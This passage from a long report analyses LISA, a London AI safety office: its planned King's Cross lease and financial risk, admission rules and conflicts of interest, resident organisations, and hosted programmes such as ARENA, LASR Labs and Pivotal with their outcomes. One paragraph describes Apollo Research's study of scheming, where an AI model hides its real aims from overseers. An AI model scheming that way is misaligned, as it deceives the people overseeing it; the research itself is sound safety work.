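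At its 2025 list price, LISA would collect about £4.9 million a year from 760 full desks. That would cover rent at £60 per square foot but no other costs. So LISA has probably negotiated a rent far below its neighbours', plans to charge larger residents much more, has been promised a large donation that is not yet public, or some combination of these. Anyone thinking of funding the new office should find out which of these are true.

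The length of the lease matters as much as the annual rent. The first tenant at Tribeca, the London BioScience Innovation Centre, signed for 25 years, according to Estates Gazette's *London BioScience Innovation Centre takes space at Tribeca*. The centre also planned to help market, let and run the rest of its building. A landlord that wants this kind of help may give a hub better terms, because a hub brings in small organisations that might later rent their own space. LISA's lease could be much shorter, but even ten years at £95 per square foot would cost £78 million, over 25 times the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants to LISA.

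### If the office is too small

LISA moved to a larger office in 2024 and had outgrown it by late 2026. Each move requires another fit-out, another deposit and months of staff time, which is a good reason to move once into a building with room to spare.

The harm from a shortage of space is easy to miss because it falls mostly on people who never come to the office. A training programme that cannot get 30 desks in May may move its dates, rent a worse room or go to another city. A new organisation may take an ordinary coworking space and miss the advice it would have got from neighbours at LISA. LISA can detect these effects by recording every application it refuses or delays only because it has no room. It should also ask programmes which dates they originally wanted.

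It is a more ambiguous sign when a resident leaves because it has grown too big. LISA set out to support small organisations, so one that leaves with 40 employees may be a success. But LISA probably also loses one of the few residents paying full price, and new organisations lose the chance to work beside an experienced one.

If LISA had waited until its current office was plainly inadequate, it might also have had to choose between a high rent and a poor location. Business Quarter describes growing competition for the best central locations, and new buildings take years to complete. For example, La Vie Zine mentions a revised 200,000-square-foot scheme on nearby York Way that will be finished in 2030 at the earliest.

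### If the office is too large

LISA would owe the same rent whether or not its desks were filled. If it paid £95 per square foot and filled only half of 760 desks, its rent per occupied desk would be £20,500, compared with £10,250 if every desk were filled. It could ask its funder to cover the difference, which would make it more dependent on that funder when the office was doing badly, or it could admit people it would otherwise have turned down.

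LISA's announcement said that no other office in London was exclusively for AI safety professionals. Letting a few floors to ordinary software companies would help pay the rent but weaken that advantage. Early signs that LISA was heading this way would include bigger discounts for the same kind of resident, fewer refusals even though applicants were no better, and staff spending more of their week finding tenants.

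Empty space also makes an office less useful to the people in it. LISA's argument for a shared office depends on researchers meeting by chance, and 200 people spread over six floors may meet less often than 100 people on one. It would be better to fill one floor at a time and keep a single dining room than to give every organisation its own quiet area from the first day.

Leaving a lease early can ruin a tenant. Ingham's sources said Merck paid a "significant premium" to get out of Belgrove House, and that tenants commonly pay tens of millions of pounds in such cases. Merck could afford this, and Meta could afford to leave Triton Square, but a charity with £303,000 in net assets could not afford a payment of that size.

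A tenant with an unwanted lease can do well if rents have risen, because someone else may want to take it over. Microsoft made an offer for Belgrove House only about a year after Merck pulled out, at a much higher rent than Merck had agreed. But LISA is most likely to have empty floors after a collapse in AI spending or in donations for AI safety. A collapse in AI spending would also remove many of the companies that might take over its space.

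LISA will probably have to commit to its landlord for years, but it sells desks by the day, week and month. The usual protections against this mismatch are a right to end the lease early, permission to sublet whole floors, and agreements with large residents that last about as long as LISA's own lease. LISA will also need a much larger reserve, because six months of rent alone in King's Cross would be £3.9 million at the lower estimate, compared with about £900,000 for six months of the full Core budget.

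For most new hubs, taking too much space is a worse mistake than taking too little, since an office that runs out of desks can rent a few more nearby. LISA could perhaps have taken less space in the same building. JLL advertised as little as 16,604 square feet there, and the 33,208 square feet also on offer would have given LISA about 308 desks, more than twice its original 120. Choosing six floors makes sense if LISA already knows which organisations will fill most of them. It has until the move in 2027 to get those organisations to sign for several years. If most of them are still paying by the month when the office opens, LISA and its funders will bear the risk for nearly the whole space.

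## Deciding who gets a desk

When LISA opened in 2023, it needed people to fill its desks. By late 2026 it had outgrown its office, so each new member takes a place that somebody else could have used. This makes the admission rules matter more, though LISA may relax them after it moves to King's Cross.

### Types of membership

An early version of LISA's rules listed four types of member. The affiliate and resident benefits in the table come from the announcement by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues.

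| Type | Intended for | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | People who want to take part without a desk | Talks, workshops and other events |
| Visiting | Individuals, including those who mainly work elsewhere | Communal areas, an invitation to LISA's Slack workspace and bookable desks |
| Resident | Individuals who work mainly from LISA | 24-hour access to a desk, meals, meeting rooms, and help with immigration, housing and administration |
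| Organisation | Whole teams | Fixed and hot desks with resident privileges, private offices if available, and permission to run events and programmes |

By December 2025, LISA described only visiting and organisation membership, so the route for an independent researcher who wants to come in every day is less obvious. They can probably become a visiting member and pay for a desk by the month, but should check first.

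Visiting membership also suits remote employees. LISA's early users included people from the forecasting website Metaculus and the AI security company Lakera. Fox and colleagues expected many applications from researchers on short trips from the US or Europe, and from people in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. Several of these members can share one desk.

LISA can withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from whole organisations, individual employees and people halfway through a programme. An office where people discuss unpublished findings needs a quick way to remove someone who leaks them or harasses a colleague. But an organisation with 30 employees should ask for a contract with a notice period rather than depend on these terms.

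### How LISA judges applications

Fox and colleagues said they would select residents and organisations based on agreement with LISA's mission, research competence and cultural fit. They drew on their experience of choosing people for MATS, and asked applicants for any references they had from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers. Most residents would need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, along with signs of humility and curiosity.

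Accepting a reference in place of a record matters because LISA wanted to help people who had finished training but were not yet doing productive research, many of whom would have published little. But a reference helps most when the panel knows its writer. A MATS graduate can easily get such a reference from a MATS mentor, while a self-taught engineer at a bank may do equally good work in the evenings and have nobody to ask.

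Fit is the hardest of these criteria to apply fairly. Members eat together and criticise one another's ideas, so one unpleasant person can do a lot of damage. But a panel can mistake similarity to its own members for fit. It would be safer to define fit as conduct, such as keeping confidences and taking criticism well, and to ask referees about that directly.

LISA also promised to review residents' impact regularly and check that the office was still the best place for their work. Unlike people on a three-month programme, residents have no fixed end date, so without reviews an office gradually fills up with the earliest arrivals. Applicants can check the 2024 account against the current membership rules, which have sections on criteria and on the review of applicants.

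### Who works there in 2026

The best evidence comes from adverts in which LISA, ARENA and LASR Labs named some of the organisations in the office. The names were examples, so an organisation missing from one advert may still have been there, and several adverts together are more informative than one.

| Document | Apollo Research | Leap Labs | BlueDot Impact | IAPS | Tarbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
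| LISA, chief executive advert, early 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| LISA, strategy document, online in April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ARENA, advert for its May 2026 bootcamp | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| LASR Labs, advert for summer 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| ARENA, advert for its October 2026 bootcamp | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LASR Labs, advert from August 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

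**Apollo Research** is the only one of the five that appears in every document. It studies scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Its researchers build tests to detect scheming, train models to scheme so they can study it, and look for ways to prevent it. In mid-2026 it had about 35 people in London and was starting an office in San Francisco. By November, according to Apollo Research's *We're hiring*, it was also building an AI security product.

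Apollo's staff would fill almost a third of the 120 places in LISA's original budget, but they may not all use LISA's desks. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist Engineer Science of Scheming*, a job advert online in February 2026, describes the company's office as sharing a building with LISA's, which suggests that Apollo has rooms of its own. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo, wrote in an early testimonial for LISA that its talented neighbours had led to several research collaborations, and that Apollo intended to stay with LISA even if it moved. It is not yet clear whether Apollo will follow LISA to King's Cross.

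**Leap Labs** joined as an interpretability company. It originally planned an "engine" that would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and return a readable explanation of what the model had learned. It later used similar methods to find patterns in scientific data. This work is useful, but its main purpose is to speed up science rather than make AI safer.

Leap had told LISA that it planned to stay for the foreseeable future. It probably left in 2025 or slightly earlier, since none of the 2026 adverts mentions Leap. Leap Labs' undated advert, *Senior ML Researcher*, describes a company of eight people with an office at Old Street. That office could have been LISA's, but CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd* lists Leap's registered address until January 2026 as a different building nearby, on Leonard Street. It isn't clear why Leap left. Its change of direction is a plausible reason,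 and LISA's promised reviews should catch changes of that kind.

**BlueDot Impact** had taught AI safety and biosecurity to more than 6,000 people by the time it planned its move. Most of its staff have left for San Francisco. In *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an invitation to a farewell at LISA, the organisation wrote that it had worked from LISA for three years, first in Moorgate, then Whitechapel and finally Shoreditch. Counting three years from the Moorgate office puts the departure around mid-2026, which matches the adverts.

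BlueDot Impact left because it was growing. According to its job advert *Head of Operations*, it had raised $25 million in 2025 and planned to grow from eight employees to more than 25 within a year. It also wanted to host 10 to 20 founders at a time. LISA could hardly have prevented this with better admission rules, but its members have lost a useful neighbour. BlueDot once found extra teachers in the office at the last minute for workshops with the British government.

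The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (**IAPS**) works on AI governance. In *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, IAPS describes itself as a nonpartisan think tank. Its featured research includes a proposal for how the US government should handle foreign customers' remote access to advanced computing power. Much of its audience is therefore American, though some of its staff work in London.

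**Tarbell** supports journalists who cover AI. A reporter at the next desk may overhear a story, which is not a concern with a research group. Journalists also find it harder to write critically about people they have lunch with every day. LISA and Tarbell would both benefit from a rule that office conversations are off the record unless everyone in them agrees otherwise. The rule wouldn't make critical coverage any easier, and Tarbell's editors have to manage that problem themselves.

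### Technical work or governance work

A commenter under the announcement praised what they understood to be a 70/30 split between technical and non-technical members, but suggested a larger non-technical share. They argued that LISA wanted to reach policymakers, and that legal and political researchers are vital for presenting technical findings realistically. They also liked the idea of a single meeting place, because they sometimes had to visit four or five locations in London in one day.

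The announcement gave no ratio. In an office for 120 people, a 70/30 split would mean 84 technical members and 36 others. LISA's founders replied that there was "certainly no rigid split" and that they would judge every application by their membership criteria. They agreed that legal and political researchers were vital, and said residents could bring in visitors.

Without a quota, the mix depends on the criteria and on who applies. The early criteria probably favoured technical people. LISA described its assessors' expertise as technical, and they had learned to select people through MATS. The assessors also looked for a record of AI safety research, which a former civil servant who is good at writing regulations might not have. LISA still advertises "technical AI-safety researchers" as neighbours on its page for visiting programmes.

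There are good reasons for a technical majority. An interpretability researcher with a broken experiment needs someone nearby who knows the same tools, and a few dozen people divided among several specialisms can easily be too few to include such a person. Policy researchers have more alternatives in London, including universities, think tanks and government. They also tend to have more visitors, which is awkward for anyone nearby doing confidential work for an AI company.

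The argument for more governance people is that a few of them can be useful to many researchers. BlueDot reported that a civil servant it was collaborating with regularly worked from the office and benefited from talking directly to AI safety researchers. These conversations are hard to arrange by email because officials often don't know which technical questions to ask until they start talking.

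LISA has no legal reason to prefer technical work. Its charitable purposes, as registered with the Charity Commission, include interdisciplinary research, public debate and the regulation of AI. It does need to take some care about politics, because English charities can campaign for policies that serve their purposes but cannot support a political party. In its advert for a chief executive, LISA asked for experience of running a "non-partisan space" where people value a wide range of evidence-based views. Running such a space will be easier if the office's policy residents disagree than if they all support the same bill.

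By 2026 governance had become more prominent at LISA. *Lightning talks at LISA* featured five-minute presentations on topics ranging from technical safety to policy and coordination. The speakers came from Apollo, BlueDot, IAPS and Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

LISA was right to reject a fixed ratio, which would sometimes force it to refuse a better applicant just to maintain the ratio. But having no target works best while there are spare desks. When the office is full, the panel's choices determine the mix even without a written target. A minimum for the smaller group would be a reasonable compromise, because ten policy researchers in a building can criticise one another's drafts in a way that two mostly cannot.

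### Who decides

In LISA's early days, residents helped choose their own neighbours. LISA put its research director, its operations director and an advisory board in charge of applications. The board consisted of people who led LISA's member organisations:

- **Jamie Bernardi** of BlueDot Impact
- **Marius Hobbhahn** of Apollo Research
- **Callum McDougall** of ARENA
- **Jessica Rumbelow** of Leap Labs
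- **Henry Sleight** of MATS

If all seven people had an equal vote, the member organisations could have outvoted LISA's own directors by five to two.

#### The case for letting residents judge

Few people could tell whether an interpretability research proposal was good, and several of those in London already worked at LISA. An ordinary office manager would have had to rely on job titles and university names. Residents also had a strong reason to choose carefully, since they would eat lunch with whoever got in and share early results with them.

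The board also helped LISA keep its member organisations. Fox and colleagues met with it often so that the organisations would feel heard and see LISA as the most attractive place to work. LISA was new and had only a handful of members, so losing even one would have been serious.

#### The case against

Suppose a new company that tests AI models applies for six desks. Apollo's leader is probably the best person in the building to judge its work, but the company would compete with Apollo for staff, grants and customers. Apollo may also want the desks.

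The bias can also favour an applicant. Rumbelow valued the office partly as a source of recruits, so a board member may be keen to admit a talented independent researcher who could soon become an employee. That is good for the researcher, but the panel could be too generous to people with skills that residents need and too strict with everyone else.

Shared blind spots are harder to notice. The other four organisations on the board all had early ties to MATS or its Moorgate office. People with so much common history are likely to agree on which research looks serious. Fox and colleagues themselves wrote that the most useful research agendas may not exist yet. Someone with a really new agenda is unlikely to have a record in the field or a referee the panel knows.

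#### LISA's safeguards

Besides supporting many research agendas, LISA planned to guard against groupthink, take outside references, review residents' work and regularly update its view of which research mattered most.

These measures do more to address blind spots than conflicts of interest. A reference from a supervisor outside the field can correct the panel's assumptions, although one from a MATS mentor probably won't. None of them would stop the leader of a resident organisation from voting on a rival's application. An office that copies LISA's system should make people leave the discussion when an applicant competes with them or might work for them. It should also include an assessor who has no desks in the building, and let residents advise but leave the decision to its own staff.

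LISA moved some way towards this when it became a charity. By early 2025, the duties of the chief executive, who reported to the trustees, included coordinating admissions. The arrangement helps only if the chief executive is willing to overrule a large resident organisation.

#### The trustees

Trustees probably don't read individual applications, but they control the charity and can influence prices, the choice of programmes and how much space LISA reserves for each kind of member. Ryan Kidd and Adam Gleave have different conflicts of interest. Kidd's programme, MATS, would gain from cheap desks on convenient dates, while Gleave's Berkeley office could compete with LISA for members and donations.

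Both also know a great deal about running such an office. Gleave had stayed at LISA for several days and praised its community of junior researchers in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*. A board without someone like him or Kidd could easily approve a plan that anyone in the field would recognise as a mistake.

Kidd and Gleave held two of the board's five seats in September 2025, and two of six after Connor Campbell joined in March 2026, according to the Charity Commission. English law requires trustees to act in the charity's interests, and a trustee with a conflict would normally leave the discussion. But if the other four trustees rely on Kidd and Gleave to explain the field, the board loses its best advice whenever one of them leaves. LISA could reduce this problem by appointing another trustee who knows AI safety well and runs neither a programme nor an office.

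### Other places to work in London

A refusal from LISA does less harm if the applicant can work elsewhere. Arcadia Impact, another London organisation, runs an office with a wider focus than AI safety. According to its co-director, Joe Hardie, most people at Arcadia's office come as individuals, either working independently or as the only person from their organisation, while LISA hosts whole organisations and training programmes.

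Arcadia runs events for students and young professionals who have not yet come across the arguments about AI safety, while LISA's events concentrate on people already doing relevant research. Hardie expected the offices to accept some of the same people, and said a few people had signed up to both. At the time, the two had no official connection and had not worked together on any project. They now have at least an indirect link, since Andrew Draganov of Arcadia has supervised research at LASR Labs, whose participants work from LISA.

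This division gives individuals a choice. Someone who studies both AI and pandemics may prefer Arcadia's wider mix, while someone who needs daily help with experiments would do better at LISA. A new organisation with ten employees has fewer options because Arcadia mostly serves individuals. If LISA turns it down, it will probably have to rent an ordinary office. LISA therefore needs to be particularly careful about conflicts when it judges organisations, which are also the applicants most likely to compete with its residents.

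The big AI companies and AISI house their safety researchers in their own offices, partly because they have secrets to protect. A small organisation can do this too if it can afford the rent and spare someone to run the office. It then controls who can see its work, but loses most of the chance conversations its staff would have at LISA.

Apollo seems to have found a good compromise with an office in the same building as LISA. It can keep confidential work private while its staff still meet other researchers at meals and talks. LISA could offer the same arrangement to several organisations in King's Cross, but it would then need to decide how much space to keep for individuals.

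## Hosting training and research programmes

When LISA accepts a programme, it lets someone else choose 20 or 30 of the people in its office. They arrive on the same morning, need desks near one another, and leave together some weeks later, which makes them much harder to plan for than a resident organisation of the same size.

### What the host and the programme each do

LISA gives participants much the same office services as it gives residents, including a workstation with a 32-inch monitor. On its page for visiting programmes, LISA also lists a pantry, a weekly breakfast club, lunchtime talks and discussion groups on recent papers. The programme does nearly everything else, including choosing the participants, finding teachers or mentors, paying stipends, and arranging travel and housing.

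Programmes therefore have to raise their own money. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs, separate from any funding LISA received. The grant would cover the £11,000 stipend LASR offered in summer 2026 for about 21 people, leaving nothing for staff or desk space.

Participants can end up in poor housing even when the office is good. In January 2026 ARENA housed its participants in a building in Dalston, near LISA, and they liked the rooms and the chance to get to know one another. For its summer course ARENA used a building in Canary Wharf, where the journey took 40 minutes each way and the rooms had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. LISA knows the dates of every cohort, so it might get a better deal by booking nearby rooms for several programmes at once.

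Programmes come to LISA mostly for the people, since any serviced office could supply equipment such as monitors. ARENA's participants often wrote that they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Residents also give talks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for example, spoke to the summer cohort twice, once about careers.

ARENA asked everyone who finished that course to name the most valuable thing they had gained. Of the 26 participants who answered, 18 named machine-learning skills and 12 named personal connections. ARENA reports the connections figure as 31% because it divides by the 39 themes it counted across all the answers, but 46% of the participants named connections.

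A host should also send one bill to each programme. In 2024, each fellow in MATS's extension phase received a separate invoice for using LISA, and MATS found that this made extra work for everyone.

### How the programmes work

The table compares the four programmes with the most public information. The figures come from ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal (which runs research fellowships in London) and MATS. The MATS figures are from *Program Manager* (2026), its job advert for the extension phase, except for the acceptance rate, which is from its *Frequently asked questions*, and the stipend, which is from its call for autumn 2026 applicants.

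| Programme | Length | Size | Share of applicants accepted | Stipend | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks, the first optional | 26 finished | About 6% | None listed; housing and food covered | Exercises and a one-week project |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | Probably 18 to 24 | Not stated | £11,000 | A paper by a team of three or four |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | About 25 | About 3% | £6,000 to £8,000 in the previous cohort | A paper or policy brief |
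| MATS extension, 2026 | 6 to 12 months | 70 to 80 across all locations | About 80% | $7,680 a month | At least one paper at a major conference |

MATS's 80% is so high because only people who have already finished its main programme can apply.

#### ARENA

A day at ARENA starts with a lecture. Participants then work through programming exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over Slack when they get stuck. Before leaving, they fill in a two-minute form, and ARENA uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. There are at least two outside speakers a week.

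The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluation take a week each, and the last week is for a project and career advice.

ARENA received 571 applications for summer 2026 and chose among them using a coding test and interviews. It reports making 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The larger number is probably right, since eight people could not come and 27 started. In the previous round, nine of the 34 people selected could not come, and ARENA added four people it had liked in earlier rounds.

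Roughly a quarter of the people ARENA accepts drop out before the course starts. ARENA also sends its decisions only about six weeks ahead, so LISA has to promise the desks before anyone knows who will attend.

#### LASR Labs

LASR participants spend the first week choosing what to research. They read and criticise several possible projects, state their preferences, and join a team of three or four. They then have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper under an experienced supervisor. Recent supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, AISI and Apollo, among others. LASR staff run workshops on writing and engineering, coach participants on their careers, and check that each team is making progress.

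The cohort size in the table is an inference. LASR Labs says that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, and elsewhere counts three papers at the main conference that year. If these are the same papers, the cohort had six teams.

Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview. LASR looks for machine-learning engineering experience, but its past participants include undergraduates, an engineer with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

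LASR is raising its stipend to £15,000 for the cohort starting in January 2027, which adds £80,000 to the cost of a 20-person cohort. It may be trying to keep up with other programmes such as MATS, which pays $19,200 for its 12-week main programme and also provides housing.

#### Pivotal

Pivotal's fellows mostly work on separate projects. Each meets weekly with an outside mentor and separately with a Pivotal research manager, who helps narrow the project and remove obstacles. Fellows can work on policy as well as technical questions.

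Since summer 2025, applicants have applied to particular mentors, a change Pivotal explained in *Applications Open* (2025). Shortlisted applicants record a short video interview, do a task for the mentor and have a personal interview. At a 3% acceptance rate, a cohort of 25 implies around 800 applicants. For the early 2026 cohort, Pivotal also offered £2,000 towards housing and at least £2,500 for computing, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

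About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows stayed on with more funding, for up to six months. Pivotal also offers them workspace during that time, so a host's nine-week booking can extend to as long as eight months for most of the cohort.

In August 2026 Pivotal also started a nine-week fellowship at LISA on defences against pandemics and biological attacks, with a planned cohort of at least 20. Pivotal argues that AI is making biological risks worse. Some of the projects are about AI, while others are about protective equipment or detecting outbreaks. LISA's legal purposes are about AI safety, so if it turns away an AI safety group for lack of space, its trustees should be able to explain why this programme got the desks.

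#### The MATS extension

The 2024 extension lasted four months and had 36 fellows. Sixteen worked at LISA, four at FAR Labs and 16 remotely. They had fewer events and less contact with their mentors than during their ten weeks in the main programme. Research managers made up for some of this, often through weekly meetings about papers and deadlines.

MATS also started a weekly series of lightning talks by fellows, staff and others at LISA, then handed the series over to LISA.

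MATS has since outgrown this arrangement. In April 2026 it was hiring someone to look after its fellows' wellbeing and run their events in London (MATS's *Community Manager (London)*, 2026). By July it had its own office on Central Street, near Old Street, in space managed by the coworking company Fora (MATS's *Office Manager (London)*, 2026). In both of its 2026 adverts, LASR named some of the programmes and organisations at LISA, but not MATS. Some MATS fellows may still work from LISA, but LISA, which grew out of MATS, seems to have lost most of the programme's business.

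LISA can probably fill those desks, since it is short of space. A new hub with a single large programme would have more difficulty, and should at least ask for enough notice to find another programme.

#### PIBBSS and Catalyze Impact

In early 2025 LISA also listed PIBBSS and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. LISA did not say how many people either brought or for how long. Pivotal counts Catalyze Impact among the organisations its alumni founded, so at least one former fellow went on to run a programme.

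When a founders' programme goes well, the host has several new organisations wanting permanent desks in the same month. ARENA does not create this problem, because its participants go home when it ends.

### What participants learn

ARENA publishes by far the most detail about its results. It judges each course by whether it found good participants, taught them useful skills, introduced them to the AI safety community and sped up their move into the field. It surveys participants before the first day and on the last day. All 29 participants in the January 2026 course responded, as did all 26 who finished the summer course. One other person left the summer course partway through.

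Participants rated their own skills out of ten:

| Subject | January 2026, before and after | Summer 2026, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluation | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Participants almost certainly learned a lot from five weeks of full-time practice, but confidence is a poor measure of skill, especially just after a course they enjoyed. Participants may also realise that they knew less at the start than they had thought. ARENA checked for this by asking whether their original ratings had been accurate. Most of the summer cohort thought so, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high.

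A better check would be easy to add. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could set a similar test of the course material on the first and last days.

Participants also estimated how long the same material would have taken them to learn alone. The summer cohort's average was 9.6 weeks, against four weeks of teaching. The average was 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning week but only 1.3 for the evaluation week, which participants found less polished. One person wrote that the course hadn't taught them much faster than they could have taught themselves, and that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. I find that believable, and a hub is well suited to providing both.

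LISA itself was rated 9.9 out of ten in January and 9.4 in the summer. In the summer, 21 of the 26 gave it full marks, but four complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate. People mentioned talks beside the desks, too little room to move around, and delays at a new turnstile.

### What they do afterwards

On the last day of the summer course, six of the 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all secured before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work in a related field.

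Two of the hiring processes had started because the participants were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs the two would not otherwise have got, but neither had been hired yet. In January, four people were in hiring processes, one of them because of the course. Across the two courses, three of the 55 participants were in hiring processes because they had taken part.

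The count of three is low partly because ARENA asked too early. Hiring takes months, and many people spend a while in another programme first. A survey a year later would be much more informative. Job figures from older courses can also mislead. ARENA reported that eight people had confirmed offers at the end of its fifth course, but that included offers to continue work they were already doing.

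LASR Labs said in both of its 2026 adverts that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had gone on to work in AI safety or security. In its summer 2025 advert, it named some alumni's employers but gave no percentage.

LASR does not say how many people it counted, when it asked them, or how it handled those who didn't reply. "Gone on to work" could include someone who spent six months in the field and then left. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, which is a stricter test, so the two figures don't show that LASR gets better results.

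Five months after the 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 people, half the cohort. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety work, and three were unemployed. Because the other half didn't reply, the share of the whole cohort working full-time in the field could have been anywhere from 31%, if no non-respondents were, to 81%, if all of them were.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS acknowledged that it found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded. One fellow joined such a company in a technical job outside safety. Research went better, with about three quarters of the fellows publishing something. MATS also reports that 57% had peer-reviewed papers, but it describes this figure once as a share of all fellows and once as a share of those who published.

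Selection makes all these results overstate the programmes' effects. LASR looks for people with strong technical skills who want to join a safety team within a year, and many of them would have done so anyway. If, for example, 75 out of 100 such people would have found safety jobs without help and the programme raised this to 90, it would have helped 15 people. A programme that took 100 beginners and raised the number from 20 to 50 would have helped 30, even though its advertised placement rate would be much lower.

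The same problem affects ARENA, where eight of the summer participants had already worked or done research in AI safety. The MATS extension selects fellows twice, first for the main programme and then for strong projects and mentor support, so its publication record partly reflects MATS's ability to recognise promising projects.

Pivotal lists where some of its 129 alumni have gone, including AISI, Anthropic's fellowship and several doctoral programmes, but the list doesn't show how common such outcomes are. Pivotal warns readers not to take its satisfaction scores too seriously, because they are easy to game and don't measure the value of research. The same caution applies to ARENA's scores.

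### A year of overlapping cohorts

In 2026 the programmes at LISA overlapped most in August. The numbers below are based on assumed sizes of 20 people for each LASR cohort and 25 for each main Pivotal cohort, and on assumed dates of 12 January to 10 April for LASR's winter cohort, which are close to the dates for 2027.

| Dates in 2026 | Cohorts in the office | Approximate desks |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January | ARENA | 29 |
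| 12 January–6 February | ARENA, LASR | 49 |
| 9 February–10 April | Pivotal, LASR | 45 |
| 13 April–22 May | None | 0 |
| 25 May–26 June | ARENA | 27 |
| 29 June–17 July | Pivotal | 25 |
| 20–31 July | Pivotal, LASR | 45 |
| 3–28 August | Pivotal, LASR, Pivotal biodefence | 65 |
| 31 August–2 October | LASR, Pivotal biodefence | 40 |
| 5–16 October | LASR | 20 |

ARENA also advertised an October bootcamp, which may have overlapped with the end of LASR's course. PIBBSS, Catalyze Impact and any remaining MATS fellows would add to these numbers.

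Pivotal's fellowship extensions would also have added to the number of desks needed. If 70% of the 25 fellows who finished in April stayed at LISA for the full six months, they would have needed about 17 more desks through the summer. That could have brought the August total to 82, about two thirds of the 120 places in LISA's original budget.

ARENA's participants complained about crowding in June, when theirs was the only main cohort in the building, so residents, visitors and events must have been filling much of the office. Crowding could have been much worse in August, though some residents would have been on holiday.

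Keeping 65 desks free all year for programmes would solve the August problem but forgo a lot of rent. Even with 26 people at ARENA for five weeks in the autumn, the cohorts would use an average of only 30 desks over the year. At LISA's 2025 price for a dedicated place, after VAT, renting the other 35 to residents would bring in about £227,000 a year. However, a resident organisation can't be expected to move its staff out every August.

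The programmes already save some space by running back to back. Pivotal started on the Monday after ARENA finished in both February and June, so they could use the same desks. Moving the biodefence fellowship to 13 April would have filled most of the spring gap and cut the year's peak from 65 desks to 49. But the earlier dates would have been harder for students, who may only be free in the summer, and for mentors with university teaching.

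People on extensions can share desks more easily than bootcamp participants can, because they don't all need to be in the office at once. Among the MATS fellows who signed up for LISA in 2024, 58% came regularly, 25% less often and 17% rarely or never. If attendance were similar, 17 Pivotal fellows might manage with about 12 desks.

LISA could also charge programmes less in April and May and more in August, and tell them the rates before they fix their dates. It should probably guarantee residents their existing desks first, since a programme can change its dates a year in advance but an employer can't close for a month.

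A more fundamental reason to protect some space for resident organisations is that they might hire people who finish the programmes, many of whom can't find a job in the field. If LISA pushed out a growing organisation to make room for another cohort, it would be training more applicants while making it harder for an employer to expand. Programmes are still a much better use of space when measured by the number of people served. One desk used by ARENA and Pivotal in turn served four people in the first eight months of 2026, while a resident would have used it alone for the whole period.

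### The Saturday AI Safety Studio

LISA has begun running its own programme, *AI Safety Studio*, for a kind of job that seems harder to fill. It is for people three to eight years into careers in fields such as consulting, marketing, policy and operations. They spend several Saturdays working in small groups, with mentors from the LISA community, on practical problems from AI safety organisations, such as how to recruit staff or design a programme. They don't need a technical background, and they can keep their jobs.

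LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* held its first session on 9 May 2026. Applicants filled in a short form, and LISA held 15-minute calls with those it shortlisted to discuss their interests and reasons for applying. The studio limits each cohort to 15 people, though the event page shows 16 attendees, perhaps including a staff member. Each participant should leave with a finished project to show employers.

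The case for this is that AI safety organisations struggle to find generalists, people who can manage programmes, run operations or start something new. Kairos and Constellation, which train people for the field, argue that ambitious newcomers take research fellowships because those are the visible route in, even when research doesn't suit them. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an online panel moderated by LISA's Oliver Kurilov, similarly argues that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract only a few.

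All of these organisations run training or events for newcomers, so they have some interest in finding a shortage. A shortage is still plausible, because a research fellowship gives someone a paper to show an employer, while an operations manager from outside the field has no obvious equivalent and may not know anyone who could recommend them.

Kairos and Constellation's own programme is much more intensive. Their first residency brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for three months, where some ran workshops and others worked as chiefs of staff at new organisations, according to their *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. An employer should learn more about someone from three months in a real job than from a few Saturdays, but people with a mortgage and a good job in consulting may only be able to manage the Saturdays.

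LISA also holds *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening mixer with short talks and speed networking for professionals considering a move into AI safety. LISA gives priority to people who don't yet work in the field, so the mixer could be a good place to find applicants for the Studio.

The Studio uses the office at the weekend, when most residents are at home, so it takes up some of LISA's staff time but hardly any weekday space. Each cohort has 15 people, so LISA could easily phone them all a year later and ask whether they had changed jobs. It should also phone the people it shortlisted but turned down.

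## Working beside the UK AI Security Institute

AISI tests advanced AI models for the British government from a building on Parliament Square, a few miles from LISA's office. A hub with a neighbour like this can gain jobs, free software and an audience in government, but it may come to depend on a body whose priorities it can't control.

### From taskforce to institute

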